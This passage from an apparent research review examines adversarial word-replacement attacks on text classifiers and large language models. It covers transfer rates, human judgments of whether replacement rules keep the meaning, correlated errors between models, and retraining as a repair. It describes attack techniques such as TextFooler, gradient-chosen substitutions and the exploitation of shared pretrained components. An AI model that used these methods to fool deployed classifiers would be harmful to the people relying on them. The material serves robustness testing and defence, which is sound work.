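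Rules built in this way fooled the 63 models on 79.0% of reviews, nearly as many as the ensemble's rules. On news they reached 39.6%, a little over half the ensemble's rate. Associations between single words and labels therefore seem to explain much of the effect for sentiment and less for topics. The ensemble's scores also reflect the words' contexts and the tendencies of the networks, which word counts don't capture. However, nobody compared either list with randomly chosen synonyms. Changing 30% of a text at random would presumably cause some errors too, so the associations don't account for all of the 79.0%.

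The PMI values also suggest that some rules may reflect chance patterns in the training reviews. Several words in the published rules, including "toilet" and "bathroom", had the highest value in the list with one label and zero with the other. Each probably occurred only in training reviews with one label, as any word that occurs once must. Under Gardner and colleagues' test with z = 5, even a word that occurs with only one label must occur more than 25 times to count as associated with it. All 63 models were trained on the same reviews, so a rule that transfers between them could reflect either a chance pattern they all learned or a lasting bias in how people write reviews.

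### Rules taken from one network

In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues derived rules, such as good NOUN → fantastic NOUN, from a convolutional network trained on Amazon reviews of electronics. They then applied the rules to an LSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Words changed | Convolutional network | LSTM | DistilBERT |
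|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

After a single change, the LSTM lost slightly more points than the network the rules came from. DistilBERT lost only 1.0 point, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the way a transformer builds each word's representation from the surrounding words. But DistilBERT lost another 1.6 points with the second change and 2.0 with the third, while the other two models' losses levelled off. After three changes, it had lost 4.6 points, as much as the others. Tests that change one word at a time can therefore make a contextual model look more robust than it is.

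These numbers are easier to interpret than Yuan and colleagues' success rates, because the edits are few. But they give only the net fall in accuracy, so they don't show how many wrong answers the rules corrected. Singh and colleagues also applied the rules to the same dataset they had collected them from. They used no control edit, so the growing losses on DistilBERT could be due to accumulating damage to the text as well as to the particular words.

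### Different data and shared components

Training the two models on different data avoids the problem of accidents in a shared training set. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports such a test, though its attack adds phrases instead of replacing words. Phrases found on an LSTM trained on one collection of film reviews lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on another, IMDB, by 18% to 34%. The two models had the same design but different training reviews, so the drop must have come from something common to both collections. On a BERT classifier trained on the first collection, accuracy fell by 14% to 51%.

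Models trained on separate data can also share a component, because developers often build classifiers on published word vectors or a pretrained language model. A classifier may inherit associations from that component. In the news experiments of Yuan and colleagues, examples found on models with GloVe vectors fooled other GloVe models 50% of the time, compared with 39% for examples from models with randomly initialized vectors. All the models were trained on the same articles, so the extra 11 points probably come from the vectors.

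Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, deliberately exploited this dependence. By studying the public component and making a limited number of queries to the finished classifier, they made a film-review classifier built on GloVe give the wrong label 97% of the time. They argue that building on public models makes classifiers easier to fool, but they compared their results with earlier attacks on other models, not with attacks on the same classifier trained from scratch. They also found that shortening real news articles was enough to make a BERT-based detector call 78% of them fake. The detector apparently used length as a clue, which no word-replacement rule would have revealed and which it could have learned from its own training data rather than from BERT.

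Even between models for the same dataset, one trigger can transfer well and another poorly. Wallace and colleagues tried their reading-comprehension triggers on three models besides BiDAF, including a version that used ELMo. The trigger for "why" questions worked 31.6% of the time on BiDAF and 49.7% on the ELMo version, while the trigger for "who" questions fell from 48.3% to 4.2%.

### From small classifiers to large language models

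Synonym edits found on a small classifier mostly fail on a large language model. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested edits from BERT-Attack, which hides each word in turn to find the ones a model depends on most, then replaces those. On IMDB reviews, the edits fooled the model they targeted 86% to 95% of the time. Edits found on BERT fooled a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model 8.7% of the time and ChatGPT 12.6% of the time. Edits also transferred poorly between the small models, succeeding 13% to 23% of the time.

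Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in which words each model relies on. In their example sentence, BERT's prediction depended heavily on a few words, while LLaMA's depended about equally on all of them. Transfer is probably also limited because the search stops as soon as the target model gives a wrong answer, which leaves the edited text only just beyond that model's decision boundary. Another model with a slightly different boundary will still classify the text correctly. The ensemble's rules have no such stopping point, which may be one reason they transferred better. Li, Chen and colleagues raised transfer substantially by having ChatGPT rank the words and by adding other kinds of edits, but these included misspellings and meaningless handles such as "@kjdjq2", which don't resemble rewordings a user would write.

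More of the loss of accuracy carries over between large models of similar size. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) searched for word replacements that made one open model fail on 285 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They then gave the edited questions to two others. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model used for the search | Fall on that model | Fall on the other two |
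|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | Qwen2-7B 6, Llama-3.1-8B 5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22 | Mistral-7B 8, Llama-3.1-8B 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | Mistral-7B 6, Qwen2-7B 5 |

Between a third and a half of the drop carried over to other models. However, a drop of 5 points is only about 14 questions. The search also chose replacements that fit the context but were not necessarily synonyms, which is why Yuan and colleagues had rejected the same method. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from questions whose meaning had changed.

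Dubrovsky and colleagues also looked for edits that would hurt only the target model, keeping an edit only if the other two models still answered correctly. As expected, the other models' results then barely changed. Mistral-7B still lost 13 points as the target, about as much as before, so that model at least had many failures that the other two did not share.

Some studies give many models the same edited questions, so the edits are not tuned to any one model. Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by a statistically significant amount for 22 of 23 models. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large, all from different companies, each lost about 9 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical order). Larger models tended to lose more, partly because the smallest ones already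 scored near the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

Such uniform losses could come from a shared weakness, but also from questions that the rewriting had spoiled for everyone, like the one about Maslow's "Ladder of necessities". Average losses can't show whether the models failed on the same questions. Suppose the edits make two models each get 10% of their previously correct answers wrong. If the errors are unrelated, both models fail on about 1% of the questions that both had answered correctly. If the errors have one cause, the figure could be as high as 10%. Kostić and colleagues have released the edited questions, so anyone could check how often the models fail on the same ones. That would still not test a replacement rule, because the language model that rewrote the questions used new synonyms each time.

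Other edits affect some models much more than others. Romanou and colleagues found that adding stray characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Word-level edits, such as typos or misplaced spaces, had a more uniform effect, with the worst one lowering the score of each of eight models by 6.5 to 9.4 points. A single type of edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. Models therefore seem to share a weakness to spelling errors, while their sensitivity to stray characters varies.

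Tokenization may again be the common factor, because a typo such as "meltde" breaks a word into rare fragments. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, 2026) changed one character in 10% of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. When they replaced the character with one from a neighbouring key, four open models lost between 11 and 15 points. GPT-4o lost 8.0 and GPT-5.4 lost 9.3, or 14.7 with its reasoning set to high. Adding filler such as "um" made almost no difference.

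In a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases, the amount of fragmentation was the best single predictor of a correct answer becoming wrong. A more direct test on 500 mathematics problems gave less convincing evidence. Zhu and colleagues compared typos with ordinary words that added the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 66.2% with the added words, a difference of ten problems. It was 68.2% with swapped letters, which caused just as much fragmentation. Because these edits are random noise, the results are better evidence about which kinds of rules might transfer than about any particular rule.

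Large models also share errors on questions that nobody has edited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, independent guesses among them would agree a third of the time. The correlation was stronger between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. It is therefore risky to assume that a second leading model will catch the first one's mistakes. The correlation does not prove a common fault, however, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

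*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an even higher figure for forecasts, but it is weaker evidence. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as causes. But it defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and the same for all three models. If three forecasters always gave probabilities close to 50%, their errors on each question would all be about +0.5 or all be about −0.5, and so would be almost perfectly correlated even if their small departures from 50% were unrelated.

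## Human studies of rules and their meaning

A flipped prediction is an error only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Someone has to read the edited text to check this, because counting flips or testing a rule on more models can't establish it. Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies in which people competed with their program and judged its output.

### Rewording single inputs

The first study used 100 visual questions and 100 film reviews that the models had handled correctly. Three crowd workers tried to reword each one so that the model made a mistake, without changing the meaning. Each worker had ten attempts, saw immediately whether the prediction had changed, and then chose the rewording closest in meaning to the original. The study compared these choices with two sets of rewordings from the program. The first set contained the rewording the program had scored highest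 for each question or review. For the second, workers picked the closest in meaning from the program's five highest-scoring rewordings.

A separate group of workers rated how close each rewording was in meaning to its original, from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning). At least ten people rated each rewording, and it counted as a success if the median was 4 or higher.

| Who succeeded | Visual questions, program's top rewording | Visual questions, chosen from top five | Reviews, program's top rewording | Reviews, chosen from top five |
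|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 18% | 21% | 10% | 12% |
| Only the worker who wrote a rewording | 16% | 13% | 15% | 13% |
| Only the program | 18% | 24% | 16% | 21% |
| Neither | 48% | 42% | 59% | 54% |

Workers who wrote their own rewordings succeeded on 34% of the visual questions and 25% of the reviews. The program did about as well, at 36% and 26%. When people chose from the program's top five rewordings, the rates rose to 45% and 33%. The program had often ranked a good rewording below a bad one, and people could pick out the good one.

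Each column covers 300 comparisons but only 100 inputs, and the program apparently submitted the same rewording each time an input came up. The advantage of choosing a rewording over writing one is therefore less certain than it would be with 300 independent comparisons, especially for the reviews.

The rating scale may also have favoured the program. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, warn that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. They recommend asking directly whether the change preserves the meaning. The program's edits to visual questions were about a third as long as the workers' edits, so raters who judged by shared words would have favoured the program. The top of the scale did mention meaning, which probably reduced this bias.

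The raters were sometimes generous to the workers too. For example, they accepted "this movie did not deliver what I hoped" as equivalent to the harsher "this movie was a huge disappointment".

### Writing rules and vetting them

The second study had 26 participants, all students, graduates or professors who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They first wrote their own replacement rules. Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to submit at most ten rules that preserved meaning and caused as many mistakes as possible. An interface let them edit examples, see the model's predictions, and check where each rule applied and how many mistakes it caused.

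The participants then judged 20 generated rules for each task, one at a time, and accepted those they considered equivalent. Only the first ten accepted rules counted, to keep the comparison fair.

| | Visual questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by participants' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the generated rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
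| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent vetting generated rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The accepted rules flipped three to five times as many predictions as the participants' own rules, and vetting rules took less time than writing them. But adding the participants' rules to the accepted ones raised the totals by 1.5 and 1.6 points, so about half of the flips the participants had found were ones the program had missed.

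The participants might have done better with more time. Ribeiro and colleagues told them that each task should take about 15 minutes, although some took longer. The participants had to learn the interface, guess where an unfamiliar model was weak, and think of edits that preserved meaning. Only half of them tried part-of-speech tags for the visual questions, and 36% did for the reviews. The program could query the model with paraphrases of every validation example, and the reported times exclude its running time. The study therefore compares the program with about 15 minutes of expert work per task. A developer responsible for a model would spend much longer, and nobody measured how quickly the extra time would close the gap with the program.

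The order of the tasks could also have affected the times. Everyone wrote rules first and vetted the generated ones second, so they already knew the data and the interface when they began vetting. Some of the time saved may reflect practice, though tiredness would have slowed them down. Reversing the order would have shown participants the generated rules before they wrote their own. Giving each task to a separate group would have avoided both problems.

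Practice doesn't explain the gap in flips well, because the program had selected its rules by number of flips before anyone vetted them. A more serious concern is that the participants, who had been told to maximise mistakes, decided for themselves which rules preserved meaning, and no independent raters checked the rules. However, at least 20 of the 26 participants accepted the same four rules for visual questions, including color → colour and What NOUN → Which NOUN. Those four alone flipped more than 10% of the predictions, so the result for visual questions doesn't depend on a few lenient judges.

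### The rules people rejected

On average, participants accepted 17.32 of the 20 generated rules for film reviews but only 8.69 of the 20 for visual questions. All of these rules had already passed the automatic 90% filter for meaning, so participants disagreed with the filter on more than half of the rules for visual questions.

The participants also disagreed with each other. Only four visual rules were approved by at least 20 participants, compared with 16 rules for reviews. The procedure exaggerates this disagreement somewhat, because the program recalculated the rest of the list whenever a participant rejected a rule, so participants did not all see the same rules.

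One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in". It turned "What is on?" into "What is in?", which is a different question, and the model's answer changed from "Lights" to "The television". But it also turned "What is on the background?" into "What is in the background?", which means the same and is better English. The model's answer still changed, from "A building" to "Mountains", which looks like a real failure, but rejecting the rule discarded this case along with the first.

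Participants probably judged grammar as well as meaning. They rejected the rule that turned "are" into "is", although a reader would understand "Where is the people gathered?" and give the same answer. Many English learners write such sentences, so a developer with an international audience might want to keep that rule.

The higher acceptance rate for reviews has at least two possible explanations. Changing one preposition in a question can change which fact it asks for, whereas a review only has to stay favourable or unfavourable, so more edits are harmless. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that the review rules contained fewer part-of-speech tags, which made them easier to check. A rule with a tag can match words that the person checking it never thinks of.

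### Published rules that look doubtful

At least 20 participants accepted the rule is → was for reviews. The rule does not strictly preserve truth conditions, but a positive review remains positive in the past tense. The same rule would be unacceptable for a question-answering model, because "Who is the president?" and "Who was the president?" have different answers.

The rule first NOUN → second NOUN, from *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, is harder to defend. It passed three automatic checks, which required the two words to have the same sentiment polarity, their word vectors to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.45, and a language model to give the new word a probability above 0.001 in that position. "First" and "second" pass such checks because both are neutral and occur in the same contexts. In a product review, "my first pair broke" and "my second pair broke" are equally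 negative, so the label usually stays the same. But the rule also turns "my first choice" into "my second choice", a change that a good classifier should respond to.

A milder case is the rule good NOUN → fantastic NOUN. One reviewer complained that it was difficult to find a station "with good reception". Changing "good" to "fantastic" weakens the complaint, and the classifier's probability that the review was negative fell from 0.56 to 0.33. The review as a whole is still negative, so the new prediction is wrong, but some of the fall is justified.

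The rules in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* replace words with WordNet synonyms, which can fit a different sense of the word from the one in the sentence. The rule brilliant → brainy works for "a brilliant student" but not for "a brilliant performance". Replacing "routine" with "everyday" turns "a routine thriller", which is a criticism, into "an everyday thriller", which hardly means anything.

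The rule excruciating → harrowing, which applies to negative reviews, can also change a review's meaning. A critic who calls a film "excruciating" is usually complaining, but "harrowing" can be praise for a film about war. In the training reviews, "excruciating" was strongly associated with negative labels and "harrowing" more with positive ones. Yuan and colleagues treat such differences between synonyms as evidence of bias in the data, but this one more likely reflects how critics use the words. If so, a model that responds to the swap has learned a real difference between them.

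### How often synonym swaps change the meaning

Attacks that search for a new edit for each input often make doubtful substitutions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the greedy search that Yuan and colleagues used. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but the search doesn't take the sense into account. In "I highly recommend it", for example, it may replace "recommend" with "urge", which fits only when "recommend" means pushing for something.

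Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word replacements that had caused a BERT classifier to mislabel 4,140 news texts. Of these replacements, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% belonged to another sense. Most of the rest changed only the word's form, such as a verb's tense. The researchers used an automatic tool to identify each word's sense, and a synonym listed under a neighbouring sense can still be acceptable, so the true share of acceptable replacements may be well above a fifth.

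Other ways of proposing substitutes did worse. Some attacks take the nearest words in a space of word vectors, and others use a language model to fill the gap. On average, the 30 candidates these methods proposed for a word included about one synonym or fewer, usually for the wrong sense.

The automatic checks did not make up for this. Word-vector similarity was good at excluding antonyms but poor at separating right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, with a score of 0.627, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentence similarity was no better, since sentences scored about as high after antonym replacements as after synonym replacements. The average similarity of 0.962 that Romanou and colleagues measured for their edits is therefore weak evidence by itself that the edits preserved meaning.

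Morris and colleagues asked people whether successful attacks by TextFooler and a genetic algorithm preserved the meaning of the original text. Ten people rated each example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below the 4 that would mean people generally agreed. According to a grammar checker, 38% of the edits also introduced errors.

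In one example, a review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. "Just memorable" is closer to praise, so the new prediction was arguably correct.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with a grammar checker and much higher similarity thresholds, which they had set using people's ratings. The table shows the results for three sets of reviews.

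| Reviews | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The fall of more than 70 points makes the original success rates unusable as a measure of oversensitivity. Some of the lost attacks may still have preserved the meaning, because strict thresholds also exclude some good swaps. Some convincing failures remained. For example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

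The surviving attacks also need checking. Chiang and Lee noticed that many of them only changed a verb's form and made the sentence ungrammatical. When they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 texts, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors per text.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, make the harshest estimate. They showed people single swaps with a few surrounding words and asked whether each preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, 24% of the swaps scored above "somewhat agree". For three other attacks, the figure was between 3% and 13%. Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is acceptable:

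P(valid) = Σ_i p(i) · q^i

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of word swaps that are acceptable. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. The overall estimate is that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too favourable to the attacks, partly because people are stricter with a sentence that contains several changes. The estimate could instead be too unfavourable if good swaps tend to occur together. With two swaps, the chance that both are acceptable is 5.8% if they are independent, but 24% if they are always good or bad together. Either way, a replacement rule avoids most of the compounding because it usually makes a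 single edit.

### Asking about the label instead

People are much more forgiving when asked whether the correct label still applies. Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers this question about 100 news items and 100 film reviews that three attacks had all successfully altered.

| Attack | Label still applies, news | Label still applies, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80% | 69% |
| CLARE | 82% | 83% |
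| Single-word attack by Xu and colleagues | 87% | 93% |

Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid. Their estimate differs from Xu and colleagues' result mostly because the two studies asked different questions. A news item can lose much of its meaning and still obviously be about sport. In Xu and colleagues' study, TextFooler's edited news items kept their topic 80% of the time, but raters gave them an average of only 3.40 out of 5 for similarity of meaning.

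These percentages lack a baseline because the workers judged only edited texts. When Ebrahimi and colleagues had people sort unedited news by topic, median accuracy was 87.49%. The tasks were not identical, but 87% for the single-word attack may be close to the best score that any text could get. The 69% for TextFooler's reviews is harder to explain this way. It is also much lower than the 92% in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, which measured how often people gave the edited and original reviews the same label. The reviews came from the same dataset, but the models and the questions differed. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) evaluated several attack methods with both people and automatic measures, and concluded that most of them produce unnatural text and do not properly preserve the label.

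### Equivalence relative to a task

The ratings suggest a reply to the objection that many "failures" are really changes of meaning. For a developer, it is enough that the correct answer for the task stays the same, even if the two texts aren't perfect paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues describe some edits as having no semantic impact "for the task at hand". By this standard, is → was is a fair test of a sentiment classifier, and the errors it causes are real.

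A word replacement that preserves meaning can still change the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether a passage is in modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can have this effect. A person vetting a rule therefore has to know the model's task, and a rule acceptable for one task needs checking again for another.

Another advantage of rules is that one human decision covers many examples. For BiDAF, someone who accepts the rule WP is → WP's has vetted 70 flips at once, and the decision still applies when the rule is applied to new questions. When an attack generates a new edit for each input, people have to judge every result separately, as Morris and colleagues' raters did.

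Participants in the 2018 study spent an average of about 30 seconds on each visual rule and 16 seconds on each review rule. In that time, a person can look at a few examples and consider whether the rule sounds reasonable, but can't read hundreds of edited inputs, so mistakes are easy to miss.

### When the flips come from the bad uses

Suppose a rule matches 1,000 inputs that a model gets right. It preserves the correct answer in 900 of them and changes it in the other 100, so it just meets the 90% standard. The model changes its answer on 2% of the good uses and 60% of the bad ones:

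| | Good uses | Bad uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Changed answers | 18 | 60 | 78 |

The rule appears to have a conditional flip rate of 7.8%. But for 60 of the 78 changed answers, the old answer was no longer correct after the edit. The rate of real failures is 2%. A person who reads ten randomly chosen matched inputs will see about one bad edit and may reasonably accept the rule.

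The rule What VBZ → What's could behave like this, because most of the questions it matches probably begin with "What is" and only a few with "What causes" or "What makes". The program checks the meaning of each flip when it selects rules, but the definition used for the published flip rates doesn't mention such a check.

The problem gets worse as models improve. A better model should change its answer less often on the good uses and more often on the bad ones. If the rates in the example were 0.5% and 90%, there would be about 95 changed answers, and 95% of them would come from bad uses. A perfect model would change its answer only where it should, so counting every change as a failure would be wrong each time.

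Real data provide some evidence of this effect. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) chose pairs of supposed synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", and altered other words in a review until swapping the pair changed a model's prediction. Human judges said the swap preserved the sentiment in 85% of the original reviews but in only 71% of the altered ones where the prediction flipped, so changes of sentiment were about twice as common among the flips. The altered reviews may also have been harder to judge, so selecting for flips may not explain the whole difference. One flip came from replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" in the phrase "a bad high school production of musicals".

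A developer can catch bad edits by reading a random sample of the flips as well as a sample of the inputs the rule matches. In the example, about 23 of 30 randomly chosen flips would be bad edits, compared with about three of 30 randomly chosen matches. The developer could then narrow the rule to its safe uses, for instance by having it match only "What is" instead of "What VBZ". This would reduce the flips from 78 to 18, and all 18 would be genuine errors.

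## Retraining on rule-generated examples

Developers can use an accepted rule to repair a model as well as to test it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by data augmentation, which means retraining a model on its original training examples plus altered copies of them. To make the copies, they applied the four rules for visual questions and the 16 for film reviews that at least 20 participants had accepted. Each copy kept the label of its original. A training question such as "What color is the jet?", with the answer "Gray", would produce "Which color is the jet?" and "What colour is the jet?", both with the same answer.

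Two error rates show how well the retraining worked. The error rate on ordinary validation data shows whether retraining did any harm elsewhere. The error rate on a sensitivity set, made by applying the rules to validation inputs that the model had got right, shows how often the rules turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A model without these faults would have an error rate of 0% on the sensitivity set.

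| | Validation error before | Validation error after | Sensitivity error before | Sensitivity error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual questions (4 rules) | 44.4% | 45.7% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Film reviews (16 rules) | 22.1% | 21.3% | 12.6% | 3.4% |

The repair removed 89% of the sensitivity errors for visual questions and 73% for reviews. Validation error rose for one task and fell for the other, and Ribeiro and colleagues found both changes consistent with retraining from a different random start.

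The program chose the rules because they broke the original models, so retraining from a different random start could also lower the sensitivity error. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report the sensitivity error of a model retrained without the copies. However, the random start probably explains only a small part of the improvement. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, two training runs of one network shared between 53% and 69% of their failures. If about half of the flips recurred after retraining without the copies, the sensitivity error would still be above 6%.

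The more important limitation is that the same rules produced both the training copies and the edits to the validation sentences. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to handle "colour" in questions it has never seen, but it didn't test whether the model would also handle "grey" for "gray", or any other rewording outside the list.

### What the copies change in the training data

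A word-count example shows why retraining works so well on the rules used to generate the added examples. Suppose "film" appears in 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable training reviews, "movie" appears in 40 favourable and 60 unfavourable ones, and no review contains both. A classifier that learns from these counts will treat "film" as mild praise and "movie" as mild criticism. The table shows the effect of adding copies.

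| Training data | "film" (favourable / unfavourable) | "movie" (favourable / unfavourable) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 0.81 |
| With copies from film → movie | 60 / 40 | 100 / 100 | 0.41 |
| With copies from both rules | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 |

Retraining on copies made with one rule halves the difference, and using copies made with the two opposite rules removes it. But the copies have no effect on "flick" or "picture", which may have misleading associations of their own.

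The training data for visual questions lacks questions that begin with "which". Copies made with the rule What NOUN → Which NOUN add them, with correct answers.

An edit that changes a question's meaning, such as replacing "What causes rain?" with "What's rain?", does more harm in retraining than in testing, where it only adds a false error to the count. The edited question keeps the original answer, so retraining on it teaches the model a wrong answer. A rule that preserves meaning in 90% of its uses could mislabel up to a tenth of the examples it generates, so developers should vet rules more strictly for retraining than for testing.

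### Fixing sentences or fixing groups

Developers could also skip the rules and simply add each failed sentence to the training data with its correct label. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, argue that this takes far too long. In their mathematical model, a system fails in M different situations, and each round of use reveals one of them at random. The developer fixes a revealed failure with probability p_R. When s failures remain, the chance that a round removes one is p_R · s/M, so the expected wait is M/(p_R · s) rounds. Adding up the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives the expected total:

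rounds = (M / p_R) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

Suppose instead that the failures form K equal groups with shared causes, and that the developer tries to fix a whole group at once with probability p_P. The same formula then applies, with K replacing M and p_P replacing p_R.

Suppose there are 1,000 failures in 50 groups, and a fix for one failure works 90% of the time, while a fix for a whole group works only 30% of the time. Fixing failures one by one takes about 8,300 rounds on average, compared with 750 for fixing groups. When failures are fixed one by one, the last one takes about 1,100 rounds because the developer has to wait for it to turn up. Fixing groups would still be faster even if only 3% of group fixes worked.

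This advantage disappears if each failure has its own cause, because K then equals M. The model also assumes that a fix never undoes an earlier one. It shows how much a developer would benefit from shared causes, but not whether they exist.

Results from a commercial voice assistant are less favourable to group fixes. In *AutoNLU*, Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues (2021) collected about 1,200 requests that Facebook's language-understanding models had misread. They compared adding each failed request to the training data five times with turning the requests into templates and filling each template with up to ten different values. For example, "Please call mom" became "Please call" followed by any contact.

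| Added training data | Accuracy on the failed requests | Accuracy on other user requests | Accuracy on crowd-sourced requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 93.9% | 90.9% |
| Exact copies | 95.8% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Templates | 70.6% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

The 95.8% means little because the test repeated sentences from the training data. More surprisingly, exact copies also did slightly better on a random sample of user requests. Sethi and colleagues attribute this to the templates sometimes producing nonsense or wrong labels, and conclude that a person should check the generated data. Repetition may be another reason. In one list of failures, users had made the request "play baby shark" 57 times, and memorising such a common request is useful in itself.

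They also found that many apparent errors came from wrong labels in the training data or the answer key. Adding copies would make the problem worse, so their system looks for conflicting labels before generating data.

### Training against arbitrary word changes

A broader repair trains on many word replacements instead of a short list of accepted rules. Xu and colleagues used three kinds of altered copy, each with one word replaced. The first puts a random word from the vocabulary in a random position. The second uses the model's gradient to pick the replacement likely to reduce the probability of the correct label most. The third uses a word whose log frequency is more than 1 higher in another class, for example by putting a word typical of technology news in a business article. This third kind protects against words that attackers use but that are missing from the classifier's own vocabulary.

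During retraining, half of every batch consisted of gradient-based copies, and the other half was a random mixture of unedited texts and the other two kinds of copies. The table shows how often the researchers' own single-word attack succeeded before and after.

| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 33.7% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
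| Film reviews | 93.5% | 61.8% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Sentiment sentences (SST-2) | 82.1% | 68.8% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% | 94.2% | 68.4% |

On average, the attack's success rate fell by 30.4 points on BERT and 21.2 on DistilBERT, while accuracy on unedited texts usually fell by less than a point. The success rate did not fall for DistilBERT on film reviews, but its starting figure of 73.2% looks unusually low, since the attack succeeded at least 82% of the time against every other undefended model. With two other defences, the attack's success rate against this model was much higher, at 92.2% and 88.8%. The model's average resistance to single-word changes did improve, with ρ on test reviews rising from 72.7% to 79.6%. The attack can try 50 words in every position and needs only one to work, so it can still succeed as often against a model that resists many more replacements.

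Retraining also helped more on training sentences than on new ones. For BERT on film reviews, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training sentences but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences. The second gain was less than half the first, although the type of edit was the same.

There is some evidence that the benefit of retraining carried over to other attacks. When Xu and colleagues ran three existing attacks that can change several words, the attacks' success rate fell in 20 of 24 comparisons. This is a wider test than reusing the same rules, but because these attacks also work by changing words, it does not cover contractions or changes of sentence structure.

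Training on unvetted changes can add mislabeled examples, which accepted rules mostly avoid. For instance, the replacement that most reduces the probability of "positive" for "a good film" may well be "bad", and the changed copy would still have the label "positive". Enough copies like this could make a model overstable, meaning that it ignores words that should change its answer. Ordinary accuracy would barely reveal the problem, because test sets seldom contain two reviews that are identical except that one says "a good film" and the other says "a bad film".

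### Missing data or a deeper weakness

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used retraining to diagnose why models fail. They took a model that did badly on a challenge set, a collection of examples built to expose a weakness, and trained it further on a few of those examples. If the model then did well on both the challenge set and the original test, the original training data had probably lacked variety. If neither score changed, the model itself probably could not handle the problem. If the original score fell, the challenge examples conflicted with the original data.

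They tested two entailment models on five challenge sets, and two reading-comprehension models, including BiDAF, on the distracting sentences of Jia and Liang.

| Challenge | Gap to ordinary performance | Original performance |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Closed | Kept |
| "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Closed | Kept |
| Spelling errors | Little change | Kept |
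| "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change | Kept |
| Reasoning about quantities | Closed | Fell |
| Distracting sentence at the end of a paragraph | About 60% closed | Fell |

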